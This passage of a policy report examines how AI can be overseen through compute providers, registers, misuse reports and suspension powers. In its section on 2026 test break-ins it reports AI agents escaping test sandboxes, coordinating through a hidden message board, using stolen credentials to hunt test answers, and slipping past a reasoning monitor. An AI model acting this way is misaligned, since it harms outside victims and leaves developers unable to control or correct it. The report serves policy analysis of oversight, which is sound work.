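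OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write short comments and draw cartoons for fake accounts on X. One group posed as Americans angry about the effect of data centres on electricity bills. Marks in the cartoons could have helped X find the accounts. The comments were too short to watermark reliably, and California's law would not have required a watermark in them. Labels will probably catch careless users more often than professional propagandists, and an unmarked picture may still be artificial.

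### Switching a model off

The operator of a hosted model can withdraw it from all users at once or restore the previous version. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. Neither a government register nor a model hub allows such a quick correction.

The US government used this power in June 2026. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 took effect on 9 June. By 13 June the company had halted access to its top model, after the Trump administration declared its most advanced models a security risk and banned all users outside the US, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026). ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Access Ban Amid National Security Concerns* reported that officials met the company on 16 June to discuss the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By September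 Anthropic was selling Fable 5 to businesses again.

The episode shows that suspension works within days. It was also a blunt measure, aimed at users' location or nationality rather than their conduct. An email address and a payment card do not establish location or nationality with certainty. The Chinese accounts that OpenAI banned that month had used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around its block on China.

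Suspending a model can suddenly cut off businesses that depend on it. A suspension law should therefore specify which findings justify an order, who can issue one, when it expires and how a company can challenge it. The law could also require developers to keep an earlier version ready, so that customers such as hospitals and banks can switch to it. A suspension order would not stop someone who had already stolen the weights from running the model.

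### Identifiers for AI agents

A website that receives an order from an AI agent often cannot tell that the buyer is software, let alone who is responsible for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of a system its own identifier, so two customers' agents would have different identifiers even if they used the same model. A bank that dealt with one of these agents could look up the model behind it, the company that deployed it, any record of past incidents, and whom to contact if something went wrong.

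*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) combines identifiers with activity logs and real-time monitoring. A log would record an agent's actions, such as the websites it visited and the programs it ran. Monitoring software could stop an agent from, for example, sending money to an unknown account. The paper considers whether compute providers and the services an agent uses could carry out some of these measures for agents that people run themselves.

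Payment companies have begun to build identifiers for AI agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, lets a shopping agent sign its messages so that a shop can recognise it. A criminal's agent can leave out the signature, so identifiers help only if shops and banks treat unsigned agents with more suspicion. They could refuse large transfers from unsigned agents, as they already do with customers who lack identification, and still let those agents read public pages.

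Activity logs may be more useful against attackers. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled hackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques did little to show who was dangerous. A better sign was software that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. A record of the agent's steps would show this, while a reviewer reading single requests could easily miss it.

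### What the misuse reports show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million that Anthropic (2026) reported for the second half of 2025. Dangerous use did not necessarily rise as much, because the totals include bans for breaching the terms of service and for use from countries Anthropic does not serve, and a single spammer can open thousands of accounts.

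Users appealed against 398,000 bans, and the company reversed 42,000, or about one appeal in nine. That rate may not hold for banned users who did not appeal, because people with innocent explanations are probably more likely to appeal. Even so, the company wrongly banned tens of thousands of people in six months.

Serious cases are much rarer but more informative for a regulator. Of the 832 hacking accounts, 67 per cent used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software, and 6.5 per cent used it to move through a network they had already entered. Anthropic rated 33 per cent of the actors as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56 per cent in the next six. The increase may be real, but changes in Anthropic's detection could explain some of it, because the company chose only accounts with enough detail to study and scored them itself.

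The September report describes misuse in seven areas, from fraud to biological research. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI agents rewrite its malware whenever security products detected it. OpenAI's June report gives no total for the accounts it banned but is similarly detailed. The operators of one propaganda campaign had asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports, which explained how they kept fake Facebook accounts from being caught. In October OpenAI also banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns, one of which had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

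Neither a compute provider nor a government register would have had any record of this. The companies that run the models could see the plans and the intended victims, and warn others. They also decide which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it selects the most notable ones. The public cannot tell from the published cases how common each kind of misuse is or how much the companies miss.

Common reporting rules could require companies to publish how many accounts they ban for each reason, how long they take to detect serious cases, and what share of their traffic nobody monitors across conversations. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires moderation reports for some features of Claude's website, including web search (Anthropic, *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report*, 2026).

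### Volume, several suppliers and private copies

Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day. Spending one minute on each ban would take about 130 people working eight-hour shifts, not counting the far larger number of accounts that did nothing wrong, so software has to make most of these decisions. Software does best where it can compare files with a list of known material. Such matches produced 84 per cent of Anthropic's 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child-abuse material. No comparable list exists for a new scam or cyberattack. Companies can reduce the problem by reserving human review for dangerous abilities and for patterns across many accounts.

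Coordinated groups can spread their work over so many accounts that each looks ordinary. In October OpenAI reported more than 15,000 accounts connected with an attempt to distil the model behind ChatGPT, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). Other groups divide the work among several companies' models, as a Chinese influence operator did according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so each company sees only part of the plan. The lead from WhatsApp shows that companies can fill in what they miss by sharing what they know, and a law could give them a safe way to do so without exchanging customers' ordinary conversations.

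People who run an open-weight model on their own machines avoid all these controls. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for online covert operations emphasises such models. Yet both groups that OpenAI banned in June used ChatGPT, even though the company blocks users in China and free Chinese models were available. Some serious offenders evidently still use hosted services, perhaps because they are convenient or better. The share that does so is unknown, since groups that run their own models do not appear in these reports.

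### Models used only inside the laboratory

A developer can also use its own model, and app stores and payment services would not notice if it misused the model. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff spent several weeks using the model to look for flaws in software. They found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic reported them so the makers could fix them, but a less scrupulous company, or one employee with access, could have kept a few to use or sell.

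Testing carries risks too. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. OpenAI confirmed the break-in at Hugging Face the same month.

The simplest requirement would be for a developer to treat its own staff as it treats outside customers. It would restrict dangerous abilities to named employees, log their requests and those of its AI agents, and report incidents by the same deadlines. California's SB 53 goes a short way in this direction by requiring confidential summaries of the risks of internal use. But the developer would write both the logs and the summaries, and could leave things out of either. Inspectors would need the right to see the original logs without notice, and employees would need a safe way to report missing ones.

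These duties should begin when staff first use a model for real work, or earlier if tests show that the model can break into other systems. A rule that applied from a model's release would not have covered Mythos Preview until after it had found those thousands of flaws.

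## What does each chokepoint miss, and can their records check one another?

A model that is missing from compute providers' records may still appear in a register, on a hub or in a deployment service's logs. How much an outsider could learn, and how soon, depends on who built the model and what they did with it.

### Four ordinary cases

If a company trains a model in its own data centre and lets only its own staff use it, there will be no record of it with an outside compute provider, an app store or a register that developers fill in before public release. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents begins only when a developer places a model on the market. California comes closest to covering this case, because its summaries of internal-use risk are due every three months or on another reasonable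 schedule, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. A state official might therefore learn of the model about three months late, and only from the company's own summary.

Few companies are so self-contained. SpaceX rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Google owns more AI compute than anyone else, yet an outside company has billing records for part of what it uses.

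A Chinese laboratory that rents chips in Malaysia leaves better records, but they are held in different countries. The Malaysian operator knows from the first day who the customer is, what hardware it uses and for how many hours. American officials learn of the rental if the operator applies for a licence under the November 2026 rule, but it doesn't need one for a customer using fewer than about 760 H100 chips. The Chinese regulator gets a filing if the laboratory launches a chatbot in China, and a model hub records the upload if the laboratory publishes the weights, but both records come after training.

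Stock-exchange rules have made some of this information public. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents disclosed a year's spending on compute for research and development (R&D). MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). MiniMax rented all of its R&D compute that year.

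A small team that fine-tunes a downloaded model is much harder to notice. The work uses too little compute to reach any compute threshold or to make the team the model's provider under the EU's guidelines. The hub records the download and, if the team publishes its version, the upload. Apart from these records, the first sign of the team's work may be a product or an attack. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open models that can run on a personal computer trail the frontier by less than a year, so a small team can soon work with abilities that only a few companies had before.

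When a criminal uses a commercial interface, the AI company has the account and the requests and can act at once. The compute provider sees only the AI company's total use, and a register tells officials whom to contact. It is harder to trace a crime back to the account. In May 2026 Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working attack on a previously unknown software flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google did not name the model but said it did not believe the criminals had used Gemini or Mythos, according to eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*. Police who did not know which model was used would have to ask one AI company after another, and none could help if the criminals had run an open-weight model themselves.

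These attacks can also end before anyone files a report. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a group that built an automated system from a coding chatbot and a set of instructions, then stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. Only monitoring during use could have stopped the theft.

### The test break-ins of 2026

Developers measure a model's hacking skills by having it break into a simulated computer and retrieve hidden text. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered real organisations' systems during such tests.

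OpenAI's case was the most elaborate. Its test machines had no direct internet access but could fetch software through an internal package store. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence:

- On 12 May, during training, an AI agent left a note for other agents in the package store, which they went on to use as a message board.
- By 26 May an agent had reached the internet through the store. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not grasp its significance.
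- On 10 July agents found exposed Hugging Face credentials. Over the next two days they broke into the company's servers, looking for the answers to their test.
- On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- On 19 July OpenAI's own security alert went off, and two days later it announced that the agents were its own.

Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, and that OpenAI conceded some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Hugging Face caught the agents because they broke into its systems, not through its records of uploads and downloads.

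The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company had found three incidents by 24 July, the earliest from April, and notified the victims three days later. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In August the company found a fourth incident, a January break-in that its first search had missed and that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to its own assessment (Anthropic, September 2026).

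Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company, according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

One contractor, Irregular, was involved in the tests at Anthropic and Meta and, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Xinhua, at Google. Some of its test environments had internet access by mistake. Curl and Rozenshtein's seven stages of the AI stack don't include testing companies, even though one such company can work with several leading developers. If testing companies had been required to report such faults, a regulator could have questioned all of Irregular's customers as soon as the first case came to light, instead of waiting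 for each to make an announcement.

Records at the usual chokepoints would have helped very little; the useful evidence was in the developers' own logs. Anthropic's models worked on the exercises for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time, which would look like ordinary inference to a compute provider. OpenAI (2026) described the most capable model in its case as a research prototype it never intended to release, so a register of released models would not have included it.

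The developers had also switched off the safeguards that apply to paying customers, to measure the models' full abilities. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. But a new monitor that checks a model's reasoning would have missed the worst one, in which Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. The monitor misclassified the surroundings as simulated because of the model's reasoning.

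California's incident-reporting law, SB 53, did not apply either. A state official told legislators in August that OpenAI's attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the law's four categories require actual harm. The fourth requires, among other things, that a model deceive its developer in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". They object that officials often cannot judge this without the information a report would give them. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading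 AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

In Europe, OpenAI did file a report about a separate case. Its agents had occupied a disused German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers had found the posts, and TNW notes that a system that relies on the developer to notice incidents first will miss any that the developer overlooks.

Early reports can also be wrong. In July Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had mostly done what the company asked while mistaken about where they were. By September it had rerun parts of the tests with altered evidence and concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and reasoned in ways that favoured carrying on. California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets a developer amend an incident report when it learns more but does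 not require it to, so a regulator could be left with only the mistaken first account.

| Case | Compute provider | Government register | Hub or deployment service | When an outsider would probably know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with its own data centre, internal use | Only the lab's own records | No entry before release; risk summaries in California | Nothing outside the lab | About three months later, from the lab |
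| Foreign lab renting in a third country | Customer, chips and hours from the start | A filing at home before public launch | The upload or product launch | On a licence application, or at release |
| Small team fine-tuning a download | A small bill, or nothing | No entry | A download; perhaps an upload | On publication, or after harm |
| Criminal using a commercial interface | The AI company's total use | Whom to contact | Account and requests, at once | When the AI company acts or a victim complains |
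| 2026 test break-ins | Apparently ordinary inference | No entry for unreleased models | Logs inside the developer | Six days at Hugging Face; at least seven months for Anthropic's earliest case |

### Comparing a provider's total with a register entry

Comparing records would help most with the foreign laboratory, and with a self-contained developer if it had to declare its clusters. Suppose a provider records 3 × 10^25 operations in a year for a customer whose only register entry declares a model trained with 4 × 10^24. The model accounts for about 13 per cent of the total:

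4 × 10^24 ÷ (3 × 10^25) ≈ 0.13

Developers normally use most of their compute for work other than the final training runs of the models they release, so an official who suspected the customer of hiding a larger model might be wrong. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. About $500 million of the research and development spending went on the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other work, including models that OpenAI did not release.

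Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6 per cent of research and development (R&D) spending on compute at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Total R&D compute spending was therefore about four to ten times the cost of the final runs, well above the factor of two to four that Egan and Heim suggested in 2023. By this measure, the example customer's factor of 7.5 is unremarkable. However, the evidence is thin, because it covers only three companies and the OpenAI figures come from press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter.

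Denain and Wu's shares also measure money, not operations. Chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the final run's share of operations is higher than its share of spending. If final runs used 40 per cent of the chips' top speed and all other research used 20 per cent, OpenAI's 9.6 per cent of spending would become:

(0.096 × 40) ÷ (0.096 × 40 + 0.904 × 20) ≈ 0.18

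If a provider estimates computation by multiplying chip-hours by one assumed speed, its total rises in line with spending, so officials could compare its 13 per cent directly with Denain and Wu's figures. They should expect a higher share if the provider instead measures how much computation the chips actually performed.

The other 2.6 × 10^25 operations are still worth asking about, because they would be enough to train an unregistered model well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The customer might answer that it used 1.2 × 10^25 on experiments, 0.8 × 10^25 on inference and 0.6 × 10^25 on a run that failed. The provider could check this against its records of chip activity. The answer would be hard to believe if those records showed 8,000 H100s training steadily for 60 days, which is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in a single block.

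A gap in the other direction would be more suspicious. If the developer declared 3 × 10^25 operations in the register and the provider had recorded only 4 × 10^24, experiments could not explain the gap. Either the developer also used another provider or its own chips, or one of the figures is wrong.

Officials should also look at total compute when tracking a company over time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI probably used more in total to develop GPT-5. Someone reading only the register entries might have concluded that the company was scaling back.

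### How tax offices match records

Tax authorities have compared records in this way for decades. American employers tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) what they paid each worker, the workers declare their wages, and software compares the two figures by Social Security number. When the figures differ, the IRS can send the worker a letter proposing a correction and asking whether they agree.

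IRS estimates for 2014 to 2016 suggest that such reports make a large difference. Taxpayers misreported about 55 per cent of income that nobody else reported to the IRS, but only 6 per cent of income such as interest and dividends, which banks and companies report. The figure for wages was 1 per cent, partly because employers also deduct tax before paying workers. Some of the gap must come from the kinds of people who earn each type of income, but it is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

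Wages are easy to match because the employer and the worker report the same amount. In the AI example, the provider reports all the compute a developer used, while the developer reports only the compute for one model. Officials could fix this by asking each developer for its total compute use over the year, broken down by provider and by final runs, experiments and inference. The developer's total for each provider should then agree with that provider's estimate to within the estimate's uncertainty, and officials could concentrate on cases where it doesn't.

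Employers also have a reason to report wages in full, since wages reduce their taxable profit. Some compute providers, by contrast, own stakes in the developers whose use they would report, which may give them a reason to under-report it. An AI regulator would therefore need spot checks that a tax office mostly doesn't need.

### Identifiers, legal access and staff

Matching records requires a common way to identify companies. "Larkfield AI Ltd" on a register and "LF Research" on a cloud bill may be the same business. Banks already use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for companies, and a compute provider could ask for it during customer checks. Officials would also need to know who owns each company, because a developer could get a new code by setting up a subsidiary.

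Each model needs an identification number that its later versions keep. McKernon and colleagues cite a US database that gives medical devices unique identifiers and lists their models and versions. Clusters need numbers too, because companies sublet them. If SpaceX rented chips to a cloud company that rented them to a start-up, SpaceX and the cloud company might both report the same chip-hours, and a regulator without cluster numbers would count them twice.

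Some office must also have the right to see all the records. In the US, the Commerce Department handles chip licences, California receives incident reports and the security agencies test models. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict what officials can pass on about companies' internal use of models, because the federal government would probably lead the response to a national-security threat. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement, so an American office could in principle receive European filings.

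A small team could do the annual matching by comparing the totals of the 30 or so developers that the EU's AI Office has written to. It would need engineers who could tell a failed training run from a concealed one. *Trust but Verify* also lists sorting incident reports among the early decisions California has to make.

Reading developers' logs is a much bigger job. Anthropic's first scan of its 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and the company used Claude to read them. At one minute per transcript, people would have needed about 153,000 hours. A regulator would also need software to do this reading, and it should preferably not use a model made by the company it is investigating.

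### Training spread over many sites

Splitting a training run among many sites could defeat these comparisons if no single bill looked large. Big companies already train across several of their own data centres, as Google did for its first Gemini models in 2023. This doesn't hide much, because the company has records of the whole run. An inspector with cluster numbers could add the sites together.

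Training over the ordinary internet, on machines with many different owners, would be harder to trace. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method that lets each site train alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging results with the others, and reported that it cut communication about 500-fold in their tests. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens with machines on three continents. In March 2026 the Covenant-72B paper reported a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, by participants who needed no one's approval to join.

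At six operations per parameter and token, the two runs took roughly:

6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^22 operations

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

The larger run, Covenant-72B's, used about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. On this evidence, training over the internet is not yet a practical way to build a frontier model in secret. It could fairly soon become practical for less capable models. If algorithms keep becoming six times more efficient each year, then about 20 months from now a run of the same size could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^25 operations to train today.

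Open projects of this kind are also easy to find because they advertise for participants. A developer that wanted secrecy would have to rent machines from many providers under many names, a practice that ownership checks are meant to expose.

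## What do these powers cost, and who could abuse them?

Officials could compare compute bills, register entries and usage logs to build a detailed picture of companies that had broken no rule. Anyone who held those records or had the power to cut a company off could abuse that position.

### Surveillance

A compute provider's billing records can reveal a lot about a customer, even without code or training data. If the number of chips Larkfield AI rented rose from 2,000 to 20,000 in March and fell back in June, a rival who saw the bill could guess that a new model was coming. If a newspaper rented chips to search a large leak, the dates might show when it obtained the files. Customer checks would add the home addresses and identity numbers of a company's owners to the provider's records.

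In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made telephone and internet companies record who contacted whom, when and from where, because such records could reveal precise details of people's private lives even without the content of their communications. This concern applies more to chatbots than to data centres, because chatbot logs contain users' own words and very few people rent thousands of AI chips.

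American customers have less protection. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that people have no constitutional right to privacy in the records their bank keeps about them, and Congress later added only limited safeguards. A compute law modelled on banking law could have the same weakness unless it required officials to get a court order before reading an individual customer's records.

Heim and colleagues would limit the intrusion by using only billing information and basic technical data, and only for customers with very large workloads. They note that cloud companies already have duties that involve content, such as reporting child-abuse material. Recording how many chips a customer uses, and for how many hours, is a modest addition by comparison.

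A high threshold protects nearly everyone, but it doesn't suit every purpose equally well. In 2023 the technology newsletter Interconnected argued that a regulator worried about foreign adversaries would want to know about even a tiny workload run by a terrorist group or a blacklisted company. It proposed constantly checking cloud customers against government lists and automatically reporting unknown new customers who start using AI chips, which would require checks on every customer. Legislators who want a narrow system should therefore write both the threshold and the permitted uses of the records into the law, so that an agency cannot widen them later.

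Confidential computing, which hides a customer's code and data even from the provider, would protect content, but the provider could still see the size of the bill. Strong privacy also makes rules harder to enforce. Anthropic supplies American security agencies with a special version of its model, Claude Gov. The software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can read neither the scores nor the prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This protects the agencies' secrets, but it also means Anthropic cannot tell whether they obey its terms of use.

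### Providers that compete with their customers

The largest cloud companies build AI models, invest in companies that do, or both. Under a know-your-customer rule, such a company would collect a rival's ownership documents and stated plans for the chips. It could pass these to its own AI team, or use the checks as a pretext to delay the rival's order while it finished a competing product.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that competition authorities in the US and UK were already examining these relationships in 2024. They expect oversight to have little effect on competition, because it would cover only a few providers and customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Few companies would be affected, but the customers among them are the ones most likely to compete with their provider.

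An independent public body could remove much of the conflict. The customer would send its ownership documents and statement of purpose directly to that body, which would tell the provider only whether the customer had passed. The provider would report the chips and hours it already lists on its bills, and would need the body's agreement before refusing anyone on safety grounds. If the body did not answer within, for example, five working days, the order would go ahead.

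The provider would still know how much compute its rival used. It could also refuse to serve the rival for commercial reasons, which is a matter for competition law. The public body would hold many companies' secrets in one place, so it would need better security than most government offices have.

### What compliance costs

Reporting costs a few large companies little. For the quarterly reports it proposed in 2024, the US Commerce Department expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds and estimated that they would spend about 5,000 hours a year in total. At an assumed $150 an hour, that comes to $750,000 a year, or $50,000 per company if there are 15. The estimate covers filling in reports, not safety tests, security improvements or audits.

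Costs that do not depend on a company's size weigh more heavily on small ones. Suppose that compliance, including an audit, costs any developer $1 million a year, and that each developer carries out one large training run a year at $2 per chip-hour:

| Training run | Cost of the run | Compliance as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | $140 million | 0.7% |
| 10^25 operations | $14 million | 7% |
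| 10^24 operations | $1.4 million | 71% |

Lowering a compute threshold to keep up with better algorithms makes the rule much more expensive for the companies it newly covers. A trigger based on company spending avoids most of this expense.

The rules could also help the largest cloud companies grow at the expense of new competitors. Interconnected points out that the largest ones already serve banks and have the staff and systems for strict compliance, which new competitors lack. The newsletter finds it unsurprising that Microsoft and OpenAI promoted the idea. But it also argues that AI start-ups would benefit if cloud companies took on checks that the start-ups could not afford themselves. Both effects are plausible, so a rule could help small AI developers while hurting small cloud companies. A government could reduce the harm by running one identity-checking service for all providers,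 which would also save customers from proving who they are to each one.

### A few countries with power over the rest

A country can most easily enforce rules on data centres within its own borders. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the cloud regions of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in October 2023 to find out which countries could do this. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres in one area. The researchers used the companies' websites and customer interfaces to record which of five types of Nvidia chip each region offered, and interviewed ten experts to help explain the results.

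They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately. Only 101 regions, in 30 countries, offered any of the chips. China had 27 of these and the US had 22, together almost as many as the rest of the world. The US had eight of the nine regions with the H100, then the most powerful chip, and the Netherlands had the other.

| Group | Countries | What they hosted |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 2 | Chips suited to training, with the newest only in the US |
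| Rest of the "Compute North" | 15 | At least some chips suited to training |
| "Compute South" | 13 | Only the 2017 V100, better suited to running finished models |
| "Compute Desert" | All others | None of these chips from the six companies |

On this account, a country in the Compute North could demand an audit before a developer trained a model there. A country in the Compute South would mainly control which finished models ran on local machines. The Compute Desert includes every lower-income and lower-middle-income country except India. It also includes some rich countries, but they could build their own data centres or use diplomatic influence.

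The census counted regions rather than chips, and none of the experts would say how many chips a region contained. It also left out privately owned clusters, smaller cloud companies and Google's own chips. Parts of the map are now out of date. Malaysia was in the Compute South, with a single region offering V100s, but Megaspeed's subsidiary there has since received Nvidia chips in bulk.

Malaysia has the chips but not the final say over their use. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that cloud companies must also obey their home country's laws, some of which apply abroad. The US rule of November 2026 goes further because it can cut off the supply of new chips to a data centre in any country, whoever owns it.

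Southeast Asian governments have responded to American pressure partly by helping with enforcement. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, and in July Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips. Local businesses bear much of the cost, including the halted deliveries and frozen loans reported since November. Resistance can also work, as it did against the AI Diffusion Rule.

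Countries that have no say in the rules have a reason to buy Chinese chips instead, which would weaken the American chokepoint. Heim and colleagues accept that an international system will last only if it addresses other governments' concerns. The US could start by giving host countries a copy of every report their data centres send to Washington. Smaller countries can also collect information themselves. Norway, which had no AI chips in the census, requires data-centre operators to register and describe their capabilities and workloads.

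### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can use an AI company's business relationships against it. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

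On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Amazon and Google, which supply most of Anthropic's chips, are also defence contractors. Read literally, the ban would have cut off much of Anthropic's computing power as well as its sales.

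**The government argued** that the military could not depend on a supplier that might interfere with its software. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. He also said that Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request exceptions to its limits. In court, the government relied more on the danger that Anthropic might tamper with a future version of Claude. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, supported the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

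Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. It submitted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new version before use. Its chief executive had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a fair process and misused a procurement law. The memorandum justifying the designation was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Two days after the memorandum's date, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very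 close" to a deal. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, could review that designation. In April the court refused to suspend it, giving more weight to the military's wartime needs than to one company's finances, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

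The conflict is partly due to differences in the two laws' wording. The law in Lin's case defines a supply-chain risk as something an "adversary" might do. The law in the D.C. Circuit case does not use that word, and the majority held that it covers a company that "manipulates" a system even without a bad motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that ordinary licence terms could now make a supplier a security risk. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress meant deliberate and deceptive sabotage.

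The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, which the wording does not explain. Lin found violations of free speech and due process, while the D.C. Circuit rejected both claims. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the court had not yet decided as of 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude from purchases under the second law, while Lin's ruling against the wider ban remains in effect.

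The government has a reasonable case for changing suppliers. No army has to accept software with limits it considers unworkable, and the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from a federal health agency in 2025. But the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement, as the law blog Notice & Comment pointed out. Banning all military contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic did not make the Pentagon's own software more reliable.

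### How payment companies and web hosts have responded to pressure

Governments have often discouraged lawful activity by pressuring the companies that support it. In December 2010 Amazon removed WikiLeaks from its servers a day after a US senator's staff asked about the site, which was publishing American diplomatic cables. Amazon denied that it had acted because of the inquiry and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal also stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, although no court had found the publication illegal. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to resume payments.

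In 2015 the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, urged Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site with an adult section. Both did so within days. About five months later a federal appeals court ruled that the sheriff had violated the First Amendment by threatening the card companies. Backpage did carry illegal advertisements, and federal authorities closed it in 2018. But the card companies had also cut off payments for its lawful advertisements, though no court had issued an order against any of those advertisements.

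In 2024 the US Supreme Court allowed the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, to pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers and banks to stop doing business with the group. Lin cited that ruling in Anthropic's case. American courts can therefore stop this kind of pressure if someone can prove it, but often only after it has done damage.

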